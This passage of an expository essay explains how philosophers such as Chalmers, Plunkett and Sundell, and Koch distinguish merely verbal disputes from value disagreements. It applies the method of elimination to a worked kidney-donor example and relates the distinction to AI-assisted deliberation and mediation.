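# Telling Definitional Disputes from Value Disagreements in AI-Assisted Deliberation

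## What people can disagree about: facts, values and words

A definitional dispute, which philosophers call a verbal dispute, arises because people differ over what a word means or covers. Two neighbours who argue over whether a landlord "exploits" the tenants may agree about the rent, the state of the flats and what the landlord ought to do, and differ only over what counts as exploitation. Or they may have a value disagreement, which is about what is good, right or more important and would remain even if they agreed on every fact and definition. The two kinds of argument can sound the same to a bystander. Philosophers have long tried to tell them apart, and the distinction now matters in practice because people who organise public discussions have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) to moderate and mediate them.

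The standard example comes from the philosopher William James's 1907 lecture *What Pragmatism Means*. On a camping trip, James found his companions arguing about an imaginary squirrel clinging to a tree trunk. A man on the far side walks round the tree to see it, while the squirrel moves just as fast and keeps the trunk between them. The man clearly goes round the tree, but the campers were evenly split on whether he also goes round the squirrel. James answered that it depends on what they meant by "going round". If they meant passing from the north of the squirrel to its east, south and west and then to its north again, the man does go round it. If they meant being in front of the squirrel, then on its right, behind it, on its left and in front again, he does not, because the squirrel always keeps its belly towards him.

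Most of the campers thought this settled the matter. One or two called it a "shuffling evasion" and said they had meant plain English "round". They had a point, since James had not shown that ordinary English gives the phrase both senses. The philosopher David Chalmers grants in *Verbal Disputes* (2011) that one might doubt either of James's definitions, but he holds that the example works anyway, because the campers have nothing left to argue about once they settle the question about language. James drew a broader test from the story, by which a dispute is idle if nobody can find a practical difference that depends on which side is right.

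### Disputes and disagreements

Plunkett and Sundell (2013) distinguish disputes from disagreements in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*. A dispute is an exchange of words that appears to express a disagreement. A disagreement is a state in which two people accept different things and nobody could rationally meet the demands of accepting both. These things may be beliefs, plans or preferences. Everyday English blurs the distinction because, as Pietroiusti (2022) notes, "disagreement" can mean either the state or the activity of arguing.

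Disagreement and dispute can each occur without the other. The philosopher Alexander Kocurek, in *Verbal Disagreement and Semantic Plans*, points out that a person today may disagree with Aristotle about the good life, although the two have never had a dispute. He also describes the reverse case, in which one speaker says that Bancroft went to the bank this morning, meaning a financial institution, and another denies it, meaning a riverbank. They have a dispute, but they may agree completely about where Bancroft was.

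A meeting transcript therefore records disputes. Readers have to infer the disagreements from what the speakers believe and want, and some people who disagree may have said nothing.

### Four sources of a dispute

Charles Stevenson, an American moral philosopher of the mid-twentieth century, distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* illustrates both with a pair of medical researchers. In one version, they both want to cure a disease but disagree about whether a treatment would do it. This is a disagreement about facts, and better evidence could end it. In the other, they agree that each of two treatments may cure a different disease, but they have limited money and disagree about which disease to spend it on. They could accept all the same evidence about both treatments and still disagree about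 whom to help.

Stevenson's "attitudes" include more than moral values. A couple who want to eat out together, one at a restaurant with music and the other somewhere quiet, also disagree in attitude, but few people would call that a moral conflict. Value disagreements are therefore a narrower category. Stevenson also thought that moral disputes almost always involve disagreement in belief as well as attitude. When a union wants higher wages and the company opposes them, the two sides may also disagree about how far the cost of living has risen or how much the company could pay and still make a profit. In Stevenson's view, the clash of attitudes makes such a dispute a moral one. He also held that moral words express approval and disapproval, but people can use his distinction without accepting that theory. Those who think that moral claims are objectively true or false can still ask whether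 an argument is about the cost of living or about what the company owes its workers.

Stevenson's two kinds of disagreement, in belief and in attitude, don't cover William James's squirrel dispute, which is about what "go round" means. Chalmers gives a similar example with a moral word. A and B agree that Sue said something false that she did not believe to be false, and they agree on how to judge her morally. A says that Sue did not lie. B says that she did, because B counts any false statement as a lie, so they disagree only about what "lie" means.

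A dispute can also be about what a word *ought* to cover, which involves both language and values. In Plunkett and Sundell's example, one speaker in a policy debate says that waterboarding is torture and another says that it is not. The first follows the United Nations, which defines torture as inflicting severe physical or mental suffering to obtain information or to punish. The second follows a former practice of the US Justice Department, which reserved the word for pain as extreme as that of death, organ failure or the permanent loss of an important bodily function. Even if each knows which definition the other uses, they can sensibly keep arguing, because they are debating how a state may treat its prisoners, and excluding waterboarding from "torture" in that setting suggests that it is acceptable. Plunkett and Sundell call this a metalinguistic negotiation, in which speakers use a word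 in competing ways to settle how people should use it.

A and B could set aside their difference over "lie" because it affected nothing they cared about. Chalmers calls a dispute like theirs *merely* verbal. The same difference would matter if Sue were facing a rule that punishes "lying", just as the definition of "murder" matters in court. Chalmers makes a similar point about "torture" and "terrorism". A philosopher can quickly distinguish several senses of either word, but when the public comes to apply the word to an act, it will also come to see the act differently.

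Writers on the subject do not agree on these labels. Kocurek uses "merely verbal" for confusions like the one about the bank, and "wholly verbal" for disputes that come from a disagreement over how to use a word, whether or not anybody is confused. Some wholly verbal disputes are worth having. For example, New York charges a sales tax of nearly 9 per cent on sandwiches, and the state's tax bulletin counts a burrito as a sandwich. Two legislators who argue over that classification may understand each other perfectly. Becker, in *The verbal dispute about verbal disputes*, concludes that at least two phenomena have an equal claim to the name "verbal dispute": "talking past each other" and "not really disagreeing".

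### Partly verbal disputes

As a working definition, Chalmers calls a dispute over a sentence verbal when the parties disagree about the meaning of some expression in it and the dispute arises wholly because of that disagreement. He prefers this to two simpler definitions.

On one account of verbal disputes, each party has a definition of the disputed word, and each would accept the other's sentence if the other's definition replaced the word. But people often have no definition to offer. Chalmers gives the example of Ishmael, the narrator of *Moby Dick*, who insists, against the naturalist Linnaeus, that the whale is a fish. The two could agree about the whale's lungs, warm blood and fishlike shape, and disagree only about whether "fish" names a superficial kind or a scientific one, even if neither could say exactly what a fish is. A tool that simply asks people to define their terms would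 have the same problem.

On the other definition, a dispute is verbal when the parties assert and deny different things. Chalmers offers a variant of the squirrel case as a counterexample. Suppose that each camper uses "go round" to mean whatever English speakers in general mean by it, and that English speakers mean just one thing. Then one camper denies exactly what the other asserts, and one of them is wrong. The dispute is still verbal, because the mistake is about what the English phrase means. So showing that a dispute is verbal does not show that both sides were right, although James told the campers that they were both right and both wrong.

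The word "wholly" in the definition leaves room for partly verbal disputes, in which the parties take the sentence to mean different things and also disagree about whether one or both of those things are true. In a slightly different version of Sue's case, B still calls every false statement a lie, but also thinks that Sue should have checked her facts and that such carelessness is nearly as bad as deceit. A thinks it is a small fault. If someone clears up the word "lie", A and B will stop arguing about whether Sue lied and find that they disagree about how much blame she deserves. Chalmers counts this as progress too, since the parties now know what they disagree about.

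"Because of" is a weak point in the definition, as Chalmers acknowledges. A critic could reply that people first disagree about which cases count, and that their disagreement about the meaning only summarizes this. Chalmers does not claim to settle the question, but he suggests a rough check, which is to ask whether reasonable parties would still disagree about the sentence if they came to agree on the meaning of the word. The worry is more serious in moral cases than in the case of the squirrel. Someone may call a practice "exploitation" because they already object to it, and giving them a definition will not make them drop the objection. Chalmers's main practical tool, the method of elimination, avoids asking about meanings. The parties stop using the disputed word and see whether they can still say what they disagree about.

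It is also impossible to tell from a sentence alone whether a dispute over it is verbal. Chalmers imagines two people who agree that the man went round some animal but disagree about whether it was a squirrel or a mouse. They too could argue over "The man goes around the squirrel", but their dispute would be factual. Similarly, A and B's dispute over "Sue lied" was merely verbal, but another pair might both reserve "lie" for deliberate falsehoods and disagree about whether Sue knew the truth. Discussing the word would not resolve that factual disagreement. A list of suspect words such as "harm" or "exploitation" could therefore only suggest where to look, because the diagnosis depends on what the particular people in a dispute mean and what they already agree about.

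### Agreeing only in words

People can also believe that they agree when they do not. Koch (2025), in *Merely verbal agreement, speaker-meaning, and defective context*, imagines two prime ministers discussing how to respond to political developments in a third country in their trading union. The first approves of the developments and, with economic benefits in mind, says that they "demand a strong signal from us". The second agrees, but assumes that the first disapproves of the developments and means sanctions.

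This is a verbal agreement, in which two people accept the same sentence but understand it differently. It is the reverse of a definitional dispute, and a mediator who looked only for signs of conflict would miss it. Koch distinguishes a general form of verbal agreement, in which the listener merely does not share the belief the speaker meant to express, from a strong form, in which the listener rejects it.

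Koch argues that verbal agreements, in which people only seem to agree, affect joint action differently from merely verbal disputes, in which they only seem to disagree. Suppose Susan and Fred are planning a research project, and Susan suggests meeting "biweekly", meaning every other week. Fred wants to meet twice a week and thinks that is what she means, so he agrees and books the rooms. They discover the misunderstanding when Susan doesn't turn up. If they had wrongly thought they disagreed, Fred would have booked nothing and tried to persuade Susan, and they would have had a fair chance of noticing the confusion as they talked. The effects differ because people treat apparent agreement as a signal to go ahead and apparent disagreement as a signal to stop. Koch thinks verbal agreements are probably as common as merely verbal disputes, but this is a philosopher's estimate and isn't based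 on a count.

### Language models, deliberative polls and AI mediators

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. With further training, it can answer questions, summarise a discussion or rephrase somebody's opinion. An AI mediator is a language model that takes several people's views and writes statements, questions or replies meant to help them understand each other or agree.

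Much of the evidence on how ordinary people discuss public questions comes from deliberative polls. Fishkin and Luskin's *The Academic debate* describes a deliberative poll as a survey of a random sample of people before and after they deliberate on a policy question or an electoral choice. Participants receive balanced briefing materials with the arguments for and against each proposal, talk in small groups under trained moderators, and attend sessions with competing experts and politicians. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, the discussion lasts a weekend and aims to get past the surface impressions that an ordinary poll records, since most people have little reason to study an issue before a pollster calls.

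Moderators and AI mediators both work with people who argue in loaded words. Can a tool meant to help detect when a dispute is at least partly definitional, and can it show this to the participants in a useful way?

An AI tool could mistake a conflict of values for a merely verbal dispute, or miss a real difference in meaning. Cohnitz (2020) says the right thing to do with a merely verbal dispute is to declare it over, so the first error could lead people to think they have nothing left to argue about when their values still conflict. If the tool misses a difference in meaning, people may keep attacking a view that nobody in the room holds or, where they seem to agree, act on a decision that they never shared.

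## Removing the disputed word to see what disagreement remains

A moderator who wants to avoid both mistakes needs a way to test whether a dispute is verbal. Philosophers have mostly tried to define verbal disputes instead, though their definitions suggest tests of varying quality. Chalmers examines three of these definitions, offers his own, and then describes a procedure that people can use even if they can't say exactly what they mean by a word.

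### Definitions and the cases they miss

Chalmers thinks that a dispute is generally verbal if replacing the word with the parties' own definitions would end it, but this test misses people like Ishmael, who have no definition to offer. It also fails when people offer something other than a definition. Suppose one juror is convinced that the murderer is whoever owned the knife, and another that it is whoever had a key to the house. They agree that Smith owned the knife and had no key, so substituting these descriptions for "the murderer" would end their dispute. But their dispute about whether Smith is the murderer is factual, because they were explaining how to identify the murderer, not what "murderer" means. So Chalmers insists that whatever replaces the disputed sentence must be equivalent to it by definition. Someone at a public meeting who is asked "What do you mean by harm?" may well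 reply with a theory of what causes harm rather than a definition.

If a verbal dispute requires the parties to assert and deny different things, campers who all defer to ordinary English about "go round" aren't having one. *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* (Cohnitz, 2020) repeats a more realistic example from *Verbal Disputes and Substantiveness* (Jackson, 2014). Fozzy, an American, says that more than seven billion people live on earth. Guido, a German who also speaks English, says that there are far fewer, because he thinks the English word "billion" means a million million, as the German *Billion* does. Guido intends to use English words as English speakers do, so he has denied what Fozzy said, and he is wrong. But the two agree about the size of the world's population. Chalmers calls a dispute *narrowly* verbal if the parties assert and deny different things, and *broadly*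 verbal if it fits a wider definition that also covers mistakes like Guido's.

The philosopher Eli Hirsch proposed a thought experiment for cases where people defer to their community about what words mean. He imagines each party living in a separate community where everyone uses words as that party does. The dispute is verbal if the parties, interpreting each other correctly, would agree that each speaks the truth in their own language. The squirrel dispute is verbal by this test. In a community where everyone talked like the campers who say the man goes round the squirrel, "go round" would mean passing to its north, east, south and west, and the other campers could agree that he does that.

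Chalmers objects that people can misapply a word without deferring to anyone. B believes that any false statement is a lie, and so said that Sue lied. Suppose B would give up this belief after thinking a little harder about lying. Then B has the same concept as A but has failed to notice what it involves. In a whole community of people like B, "lie" would still express that concept, so A and B would still be contradicting each other. Their dispute would therefore not count as verbal on Hirsch's test, even though they agree about everything Sue did.

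In another formulation, Hirsch calls a dispute merely verbal if each side can plausibly interpret the other as speaking a language in which what they say is true. Kocurek points out how much depends on "plausibly". As Hirsch recognises, an interpreter who makes strange enough assumptions can read almost any statement as true. A mediator too eager to find common ground could mistake a real conflict for a verbal one in this way.

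Chalmers's own definition, that a verbal dispute arises wholly because the parties disagree about what a word means, covers Guido and B as well as the campers. The disagreement about meaning has to explain what they are disputing, not just start the dispute. If two people fell out over a word and then contradicted each other out of spite, their later disputes would not be verbal. "Meaning" here is also more than the list of things a word applies to. People who disagreed about whether O.J. Simpson was a murderer would have listed different murderers, but they meant the same by "murderer". So applying "harm" to different policies isn't enough to show that two people mean different things by it.

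In the lecture slides *Verbal Disputes and Philosophical Progress*, Chalmers tries his rough check on the words "planet" and "killed". If people agree on what "planet" means, they will agree about whether Pluto is one, but they may agree on what "killed" means and still disagree about whether Oswald killed Kennedy. The check has exceptions, since agreeing about a word might make people more cooperative in general, so that they also give way on a question of substance. Agreement soon after a mediator clarifies a term therefore doesn't prove that the term was the problem.

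### Banning the word

The method of elimination makes it unnecessary to define anything. It has three steps:

1. Ban the disputed word.
2. Look for a sentence without that word that the parties also disagree about. The disagreement must be *substantive*, meaning that it is about more than words, and it must be part of the original dispute.
3. If there is such a sentence, the original dispute was not wholly verbal, or there is at least a substantive dispute close by. If there is none, the original dispute was wholly verbal, unless the parties have run out of words for what divides them.

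With "murderer" banned, people could still disagree about whether Simpson slashed his ex-wife's neck with a knife, so their dispute was about more than the word. With "planet" banned, it is hard to find anything left to dispute about Pluto. For use in conversation, Chalmers suggests asking the parties whether they can say what they disagree about, or some part of it, without using or mentioning the word. If the new sentence contains another doubtful word, they can ban that too and try again. To save time, they can ban obvious synonyms from the start.

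The second step requires a way to tell whether one dispute is part of another. Under Chalmers's test, the new dispute is part of the original one if the parties, when reasonable, would agree that the original sentence was true once they agreed that the new sentence was true, and likewise if they agreed that the new sentence was false, would agree that the original was false.

Chalmers makes an exception when two people would agree only because they had settled what the word means. Suppose they let the president of an astronomical society decide the meaning of "planet". They know what a certain astronomer thinks about Pluto, but they disagree about whether that astronomer is the president. Settling who is president would settle their dispute about Pluto, but only by settling what "planet" means, so Chalmers does not count that disagreement.

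The advice to drop a disputed word is older than Chalmers's paper. The Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess recommended a related technique, precization, in which people keep the word but make it more precise, possibly in several incompatible ways. In his 2008 essay "Taboo Your Words", Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, told people in a dispute to describe what they have in mind without the disputed word or its synonyms, as players do in the party game Taboo. The hope of dissolving philosophical problems this way goes back at least to Rudolf Carnap. In a book chapter with the same title as the slides, Chalmers writes that Carnap tried to dissolve even the mind–body problem as a verbal dispute, and that he himself considers more philosophical disputes substantive than Carnap did.

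### Ana, Ben and the kidney donors

Suppose that a health service proposes to pay people who give a kidney to a stranger. Ana says that paying kidney donors is exploitation, and Ben says that it isn't. When a moderator asks them what they mean, they give these definitions:

- Ana: exploitation is gaining from a deal that someone accepts only because they are poor.
- Ben: exploitation is gaining from a deal that leaves a poor person worse off than they would have been without it.

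Ana and Ben agree that most donors would be poor and would refuse if they could get the money any other way. The moderator bans "exploitation" and close substitutes such as "taking advantage", then asks what they still disagree about.

Ana and Ben may find that no disagreement remains. Perhaps they both think that the donors would end up better off and that the law should allow the payments. Ana was saying that poverty would drive people to donate, Ben was saying that the donors would gain, and each accepts the other's claim. In that case, their dispute was wholly verbal. It was also merely verbal, unless something else depends on the word, such as a law against "exploiting" donors.

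Or they may disagree about what would happen to the donors. Ana thinks lost wages and later illness would leave most of them worse off within five years, while Ben thinks the money would more than make up for this. They agree that the law should forbid the payments if Ana is right and allow them if Ben is. The moderator can write a new sentence: "Most paid donors will be worse off in five years than if they had kept the kidney." Researchers could investigate this by comparing donors with similar people who did not donate.

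Chalmers's test shows how this new dispute relates to the one about exploitation. If Ana and Ben agreed that the donors would be worse off, Ben would accept that the payments were exploitation, and the original dispute would end. If they agreed that the donors would be better off, Ana would still call the payments exploitation, because her definition requires only that people accept out of poverty. The new sentence therefore meets half of the test. Their dispute is partly verbal, because good evidence would settle the question that matters to them both but might still leave them to agree on what the word means.

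A third possibility is that Ana and Ben agree on all the facts, including that the donors would end up better off, but Ana thinks the law should forbid the payments and Ben thinks it should allow them. Ana believes that nobody should have to sell part of their body to pay the rent, while Ben believes that the state has no business taking away a poor person's best option. This is a value disagreement, and following up the donors would not help resolve it because Ana and Ben already agree about what would happen to them.

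Ana and Ben's disagreement over whether to ban the payments isn't part of their dispute over "exploitation", as long as they both stick to their definitions. Ben would still deny that the payments were exploitation if he came to support a ban, since the donors gain, and Ana would still call them exploitation if she came to support allowing them. This is one reason for the words "close by" in the third step. Chalmers thinks the method is still useful in such cases because it directs people to the substantive dispute. A mediator who told Ana and Ben that they were only arguing about a word would be right about their dispute over "exploitation" but would miss their conflict over the law.

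Kocurek's more formal account leads to the same results. Each party keeps their own beliefs but borrows the other's meaning. The test is whether Ana would still say yes to "Paying kidney donors is exploitation" if she used "exploitation" as Ben does, and whether Ben would still say no if he used it as Ana does. If both answers would change, their disagreement over the sentence is wholly verbal. If only one would change, it is partly verbal, and if neither would, it is not verbal at all.

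| What remains without the word | Would donors end up worse off? | Should the law forbid the payments? | The dispute over "exploitation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Both say no | Both say no | Wholly verbal |
| A factual disagreement | Ana says yes, Ben says no | Both say only if donors would end up worse off | Partly verbal |
| A value disagreement | Both say no | Ana says yes, Ben says no | Wholly verbal, but with a value disagreement beside it |

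These results depend on how Ana and Ben define "exploitation". If Ana had used the word as Ben does, their disagreement about what happens to the donors would have met both halves of Chalmers's test, and the dispute would have been entirely factual. If Ana chose the word because she wants a ban, her stated definition may leave out what matters most to her.

### Numbering the senses

In some disputes, the parties give rival answers to a question such as "What is freedom?" or "What is exploitation?" Chalmers recommends a version of the method for these disputes, which he calls the subscript gambit. The parties ban the disputed word, X, and introduce two new terms, X1 and X2, one defined by each answer. They then check whether they have a substantive disagreement involving X1 or X2 whose resolution would at least partly resolve the original dispute.

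His main example is free will. One philosopher says freedom is the ability to do what one wants, and another says it is the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices. Call these freedom1 and freedom2. The philosophers may disagree about whether people need freedom2 to be morally responsible, and they can then argue about that. Or they may agree that freedom1 is somewhat valuable and brings a modest kind of responsibility, and that freedom2 would be more valuable still. In that case, they were probably disagreeing only about which of the two should be called "freedom".

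Ana and Ben can do the same. In the version where they disagree about the law, they both accept that the payments are exploitation1 and not exploitation2. Ana thinks the law should forbid exploitation1 when it involves parts of the body. Ben thinks only exploitation2 would justify a ban. A group could discuss this without deciding what "exploitation" means.

One of them might protest that they still disagree about which of the two *really is* exploitation. Chalmers replies that if people agree about everything else, the remaining question is how a community uses a word, which linguists and psychologists can study, or how it ought to use it. He grants that the answer could have practical consequences. For example, somebody might offer a prize that pays out only if the man goes round the squirrel, but people could settle who gets the money by finding out what "go round" means. By contrast,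 if the path of an asteroid depended on where a certain particle was, studying language would not tell people where the asteroid was heading.

Chalmers prefers to ask what people want to use a concept for. They might use "exploitation" to identify deals that the law should forbid, or deals after which somebody deserves compensation. These purposes may call for different definitions, and a group that sees this may not need to choose just one.

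Cohnitz's paper gives a reason to be cautious about definitions that people produce on request. Suppose one person defines a bachelor as a man and another as an unmarried person. Both are wrong about their own usage, since neither would call a husband or a single woman a bachelor. Going through examples together would show them that they had meant the same thing all along. Cohnitz therefore thinks that what matters is how people would apply a word to real and imagined cases, not their theory of what it means. Someone using the subscript gambit can check a definition this way. If Ana would not object to a dangerous, well-paid job that people take only because they are poor, then exploitation1 isn't what she means by "exploitation".

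### Objections and rival accounts

Chalmers says the method of elimination is a heuristic, not a mechanical procedure. It can't define verbal disputes, because the second step tells people to look for a disagreement that isn't verbal, and they need some idea of what that is before they begin. He thinks they can use clear cases to help them judge unclear ones. Almost anybody can see that a disagreement about whether donors fall ill is about more than words. If the new sentence is also unclear, they can repeat the procedure until they reach one that isn't. How well this works depends on whether they reach a clear sentence before they run out of other words to use.

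Failing to find a new sentence is also weaker evidence than finding one. Chalmers treats failure as evidence that a dispute is wholly verbal, but people might fail for other reasons. A person who has thought hard about organ sales can restate an objection in half a dozen ways, while someone with the same objection and less practice may only be able to call the sales exploitation. A moderator who concluded that the second person had no real objection would be penalising them for being less articulate.

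Koch reports another criticism of Chalmers's definition, also made by the philosopher Vermeulen, that it requires speakers to have opinions about what their words mean. Vermeulen instead looks at *speaker's meaning*, which is what a person intends to get across by saying something. On this account, a dispute is verbal if what one person means by a sentence is compatible with what the other means by denying it, and each wrongly thinks the other is rejecting what they meant. Suppose Ana means that poverty drives the donors and Ben means that the donors gain. These claims are compatible, so the dispute is verbal if Ana thinks Ben is denying the role of poverty and Ben thinks Ana is denying that the donors gain.

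Chalmers partly answers this by allowing the beliefs about meaning to be tacit, so that a person may hold them without being able to put them into words. Cohnitz thinks that even this assumes too much, because young children use words long before they can think about what words mean. But Chalmers also suggests asking what people would say if they agreed on the meaning, which doesn't require them to have any beliefs about it now. Koch adds that Chalmers might accept "meaning" as speaker's meaning, which would bring the two accounts close together. The criticism doesn't undermine the method of elimination, because people can stop using a word whether or not they have beliefs about its meaning.

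The two accounts differ on disputes that continue after people exchange definitions. If Ana and Ben understand each other but keep arguing about the word, their dispute is no longer verbal in Vermeulen's sense, because neither misunderstands the other. Chalmers could still call it verbal, because it arises from a disagreement about meaning.

According to Knoll (2021), in *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited*, philosophers broadly agree that people in a merely verbal dispute use some key expression differently and have no relevant disagreement about the subject under discussion. Jenkins (2013), in *Merely Verbal Disputes*, builds a definition from these two conditions, adding that the parties must be sincere and must appear to disagree only because they use language differently. The sincerity requirement rules out actors in a play and people playing devil's advocate, whom Cohnitz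 thinks Chalmers's definition wrongly includes. Cohnitz would also require that the parties themselves feel that they disagree, so two people who know they agree aren't having a verbal dispute, even if onlookers think they disagree.

Jenkins's definition is only as clear as the notion of a subject matter. Miller (2022), in *Merely verbal disputes and common ground*, gives the example of friends in a pub discussing the 2016 US primaries. Aidan says that Bernie Sanders won "the election" with 79.6 per cent of the vote, and Evan replies that it was 69.8 per cent. Aidan means Alaska and Evan means Hawaii, and both are right. Miller thinks that Jenkins's definition gives no principled way to decide whether they share a subject matter, since in one sense they are both talking about how well Sanders did. He proposes looking instead at the common ground, the claims that everyone in a conversation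 accepts and takes the others to accept. Aidan and Evan both accept both results, but each fails to recognise that the other is stating one of them.

Whether Ana and Ben's dispute is merely verbal can depend on its subject. When they agree about what would happen to the donors but not about the law, their dispute is merely verbal if the subject is the donors' fate, but not if it is what the government should do. Which subject applies depends on why they are having the conversation, so a moderator can't determine it by analysing the sentence they started with.

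Cohnitz doubts that people can always restate a purely conceptual difference. In an example from Chalmers, humans look at two apples on a table and say that there are two objects. Martians say that there are three, because they also count the pair as an object. The two groups might agree that there are two "h-objects" and three "m-objects". But if each group has its own basic concept of existence and can't acquire the other's, the humans will insist that the third object doesn't really exist, the Martians will insist that it does, and nobody will be able to put the difference into simpler words.

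Chalmers's method would imply that this is a substantive disagreement about a basic concept, but Cohnitz thinks the humans and the Martians are still talking past one another. Cohnitz calls this a *deep* conceptual disagreement. In a *shallow* one, both parties have the concepts they need to tell the two meanings apart, and they would stop disagreeing if they did so and were fully rational. Only shallow disagreements lead to merely verbal disputes, because only shallow ones are easy to resolve.

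One reply is that deep disagreements are probably rare among people who grew up with the same language. Ana and Ben, for example, have no trouble understanding each other's definitions of exploitation. Chalmers likewise thinks people can seldom claim to have reached a concept too basic to restate. The objection is more serious for words like "ought", where it is harder to show that two people share a concept. Cohnitz concedes that the tests discussed here can't establish that a disagreement is deep, and that anyone who thinks one is deep needs independent evidence.

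A correct diagnosis that a dispute is merely verbal applies only to the people who are arguing. Jackson treats being merely verbal as a defect in a conversation, and Knoll argues that people can have a merely verbal dispute about a good question. Even if Ana and Ben have been talking past each other, it may still be worth others asking whether paying for kidneys is exploitation.

### Applying the method to other people's arguments

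Ana and Ben began with the same two sentences in all three versions of their story, so a mediator, whether a person or a language model, has to ask them questions to tell the versions apart. A model might guess from general usage what people tend to mean by "exploitation", which could help it ask good questions, but Ana may not use the word as most people do.

Choosing which word to ban also takes thought. Knoll points out that a misunderstanding can come from an expression nobody has said aloud. People may argue about whether a scheme is "fair" because they have different ideas of who counts as a donor. A program that searched a transcript for loaded words would ban "fair" and miss the source of the confusion.

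The mediator then has to find sentences that both parties accept as statements of what they think. If a paraphrase of Ana's view mentioned the donors' poverty but left out her wish for a ban, Ben would agree with all of it, and their value disagreement would seem to have disappeared. Ana is the best person to notice the omission, so she needs a chance to read and reject the paraphrase. Asking each of them directly what they want done also helps, since two people can describe a policy the same way and vote differently on it.

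The mediator must also decide when to stop. When Ana says that the law should forbid the payments, a mediator could ban "should", and then "ought" and "wrong", until she could no longer say what she thinks. Her silence would not show that she and Ben agree. Chalmers would say that they had reached a bedrock dispute, one they have no simpler words for. To stop in time, the mediator has to recognise that Ana has already stated a value and that Ben understands and rejects it.

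## When an argument about a word is an argument about values

The method of elimination works best when people have other words for what divides them. Once Ana and Ben stopped saying "exploitation", they could still argue about whether the law should forbid payments for kidneys. The method is less useful in a bedrock dispute, where the parties really disagree but have no simpler words for their disagreement. It can also fail in a metalinguistic negotiation, where the parties have other words but good reasons to keep arguing about the one a moderator wants to ban.

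### Running out of words

Chalmers introduces bedrock disputes with an argument between a Kantian and a consequentialist about when an act is right. A consequentialist judges an act by its results, while a Kantian asks whether one could want everyone to follow the rule behind it. Suppose a doctor lies to a dying patient to spare him distress. The two agree about what the doctor said, that the patient believed it, and that it made his last week happier, but the consequentialist says the lie was right and the Kantian says it was not.

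A moderator bans the word "right" and replaces it with two numbered terms. An act is right1 if it follows a rule one could want everybody to follow, and right2 if it makes people happier than any alternative would. Both parties accept that the doctor's lie was right2 and not right1. They can still say what they disagree about, because the Kantian thinks people always ought to do what is right1. But "ought" here means nearly the same as "right", so the moderator bans it too and defines ought1 and ought2 in the same way. The two now agree that the doctor ought2 to have lied and ought1 not to have. Once the moderator has banned every moral word, they accept all the same sentences and cannot state any disagreement.

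For most words, if the parties ban the word and can then no longer state their disagreement, the dispute was verbal. Chalmers thinks that with moral words, this means only that the parties have run out of words. He compares them to speakers of a language with just one moral word, "good". If they banned it, they could not state any moral disagreement, but this would not show that they had been arguing about language. English has many more moral words, but banning them all has the same effect.

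That comparison shows only that silence is inconclusive. Chalmers relies mainly on intuition for the stronger claim that the Kantian and the consequentialist really do disagree, and he acknowledges that some philosophers would resist it. Some moral subjectivists, who think that moral claims depend on somebody's preferences, would call the dispute verbal once the parties agreed on all the non-moral facts. Those who think the dispute is real can appeal to G. E. Moore's "open question" argument. Someone can accept any non-moral description of an act, such as "it makes people happiest", and still sensibly ask whether the act is right, which suggests that "right" means something else. If a concept keeps appearing in analyses of other concepts but resists analysis itself, Chalmers also treats that as evidence that the concept is bedrock. He regards all these tests as fallible.

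A mediator does not have to settle which theory of the word "right" is correct. If the consequentialist would tell the lie and the Kantian would not, their plans conflict, which is enough for a disagreement in Plunkett and Sundell's sense. Two doctors who held these views and shared a ward would still have to decide what to tell their patients.

Reaching a bedrock concept, one that people cannot restate in simpler terms, need not end the conversation either. Chalmers distinguishes such concepts from claims that people cannot argue for. The Kantian can ask whether the consequentialist would want to die believing a lie, and the consequentialist can ask whether the Kantian would refuse to lie even to save a life. Both are giving reasons, though neither has found a more basic word for what they are arguing about.

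Some non-moral words may also be bedrock. Two people might agree about everything a mouse does and everything that happens in its brain, and still disagree about whether it is conscious. They could restate the question using "has experiences", but that is close to a synonym. If they agreed about a vehicle's wheels, engine and use, and disagreed only about whether it was a car, they would be arguing about a word. Chalmers thinks most words are like "car", so people cannot protect a favourite term from scrutiny just by calling it bedrock.

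His account assumes that some disputes are more basic than others. A dispute about whether a killing was murder may come down to whether the killer ought to have done it, but he thinks the reverse explanation works less well. A holist would object that no concept is more basic than the rest, because words form a web in which each helps to explain its neighbours. If so, one could clarify "ought" using "murder" as well as the reverse, and the method of elimination would have no natural stopping point.

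Chalmers admits that he has no conclusive reply to the holist's objection. He argues instead that even if no moral word is the most basic, the Kantian and the consequentialist cannot state their disagreement without using some word from the moral family. That is enough for someone running a discussion, who can stop banning words when only moral words are left. The objection is still a reason not to translate everything participants say into "ought" and "wrong", because a person may have a firm view about what is cruel and no general view about what people ought to do.

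### From "they disagree" to "they mean the same"

Many philosophers have argued that if the Kantian and the consequentialist really disagree about what is right, they must mean the same thing by "right". Plunkett and Sundell trace this pattern of argument to a story in the philosopher R. M. Hare's 1952 book *The Language of Morals*. They retell the story but reject its stereotypes of native peoples. A missionary lands on an island of cannibals who, like him, use "good" as a general word of praise. They apply it to people who are bold and burly and collect more scalps than average, while he applies it to the meek and gentle. The islanders understand that he is praising people when he uses the word, and are surprised only by which people he praises.

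Hare used the story of the missionary and the islanders against theories that make the meaning of "good" depend on what people apply it to. On such a theory, the missionary's word would partly mean "doing no murder", and the islanders' word would partly mean "productive of maximum scalps". Each side would be speaking the truth in its own language, and they would have nothing to disagree about. Hare thought they obviously do disagree, so he concluded that "good" means the same for both and that its meaning lies in the attitude it expresses.

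Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons made a similar case in 1993 with a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth. Two planets are exactly alike except that people's use of moral words responds to one natural property on Earth and to a different one on Moral Twin Earth. Plunkett and Sundell fill in the details. "Morally right" means something like "producing the most welfare overall" on Earth, and something like "in accord with Kant's categorical imperative" on Moral Twin Earth. Kant's principle is that one should act only on rules one could want everybody to follow. Bob, from Earth, meets Chris, from Moral Twin Earth, and says lying to make people happier is often morally right. Chris says it never is. Horgan and Timmons think people like Bob and Chris would have a genuine moral disagreement, and that we can explain it only by taking their moral words to mean the same thing.

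The argument from disagreement to shared meaning has four steps:

1. The two speakers really disagree.
2. If they really disagree, then what one of them literally says contradicts what the other literally says.
3. If they meant different things by the disputed word, their statements would almost certainly not contradict each other.
4. So they mean the same thing by the word.

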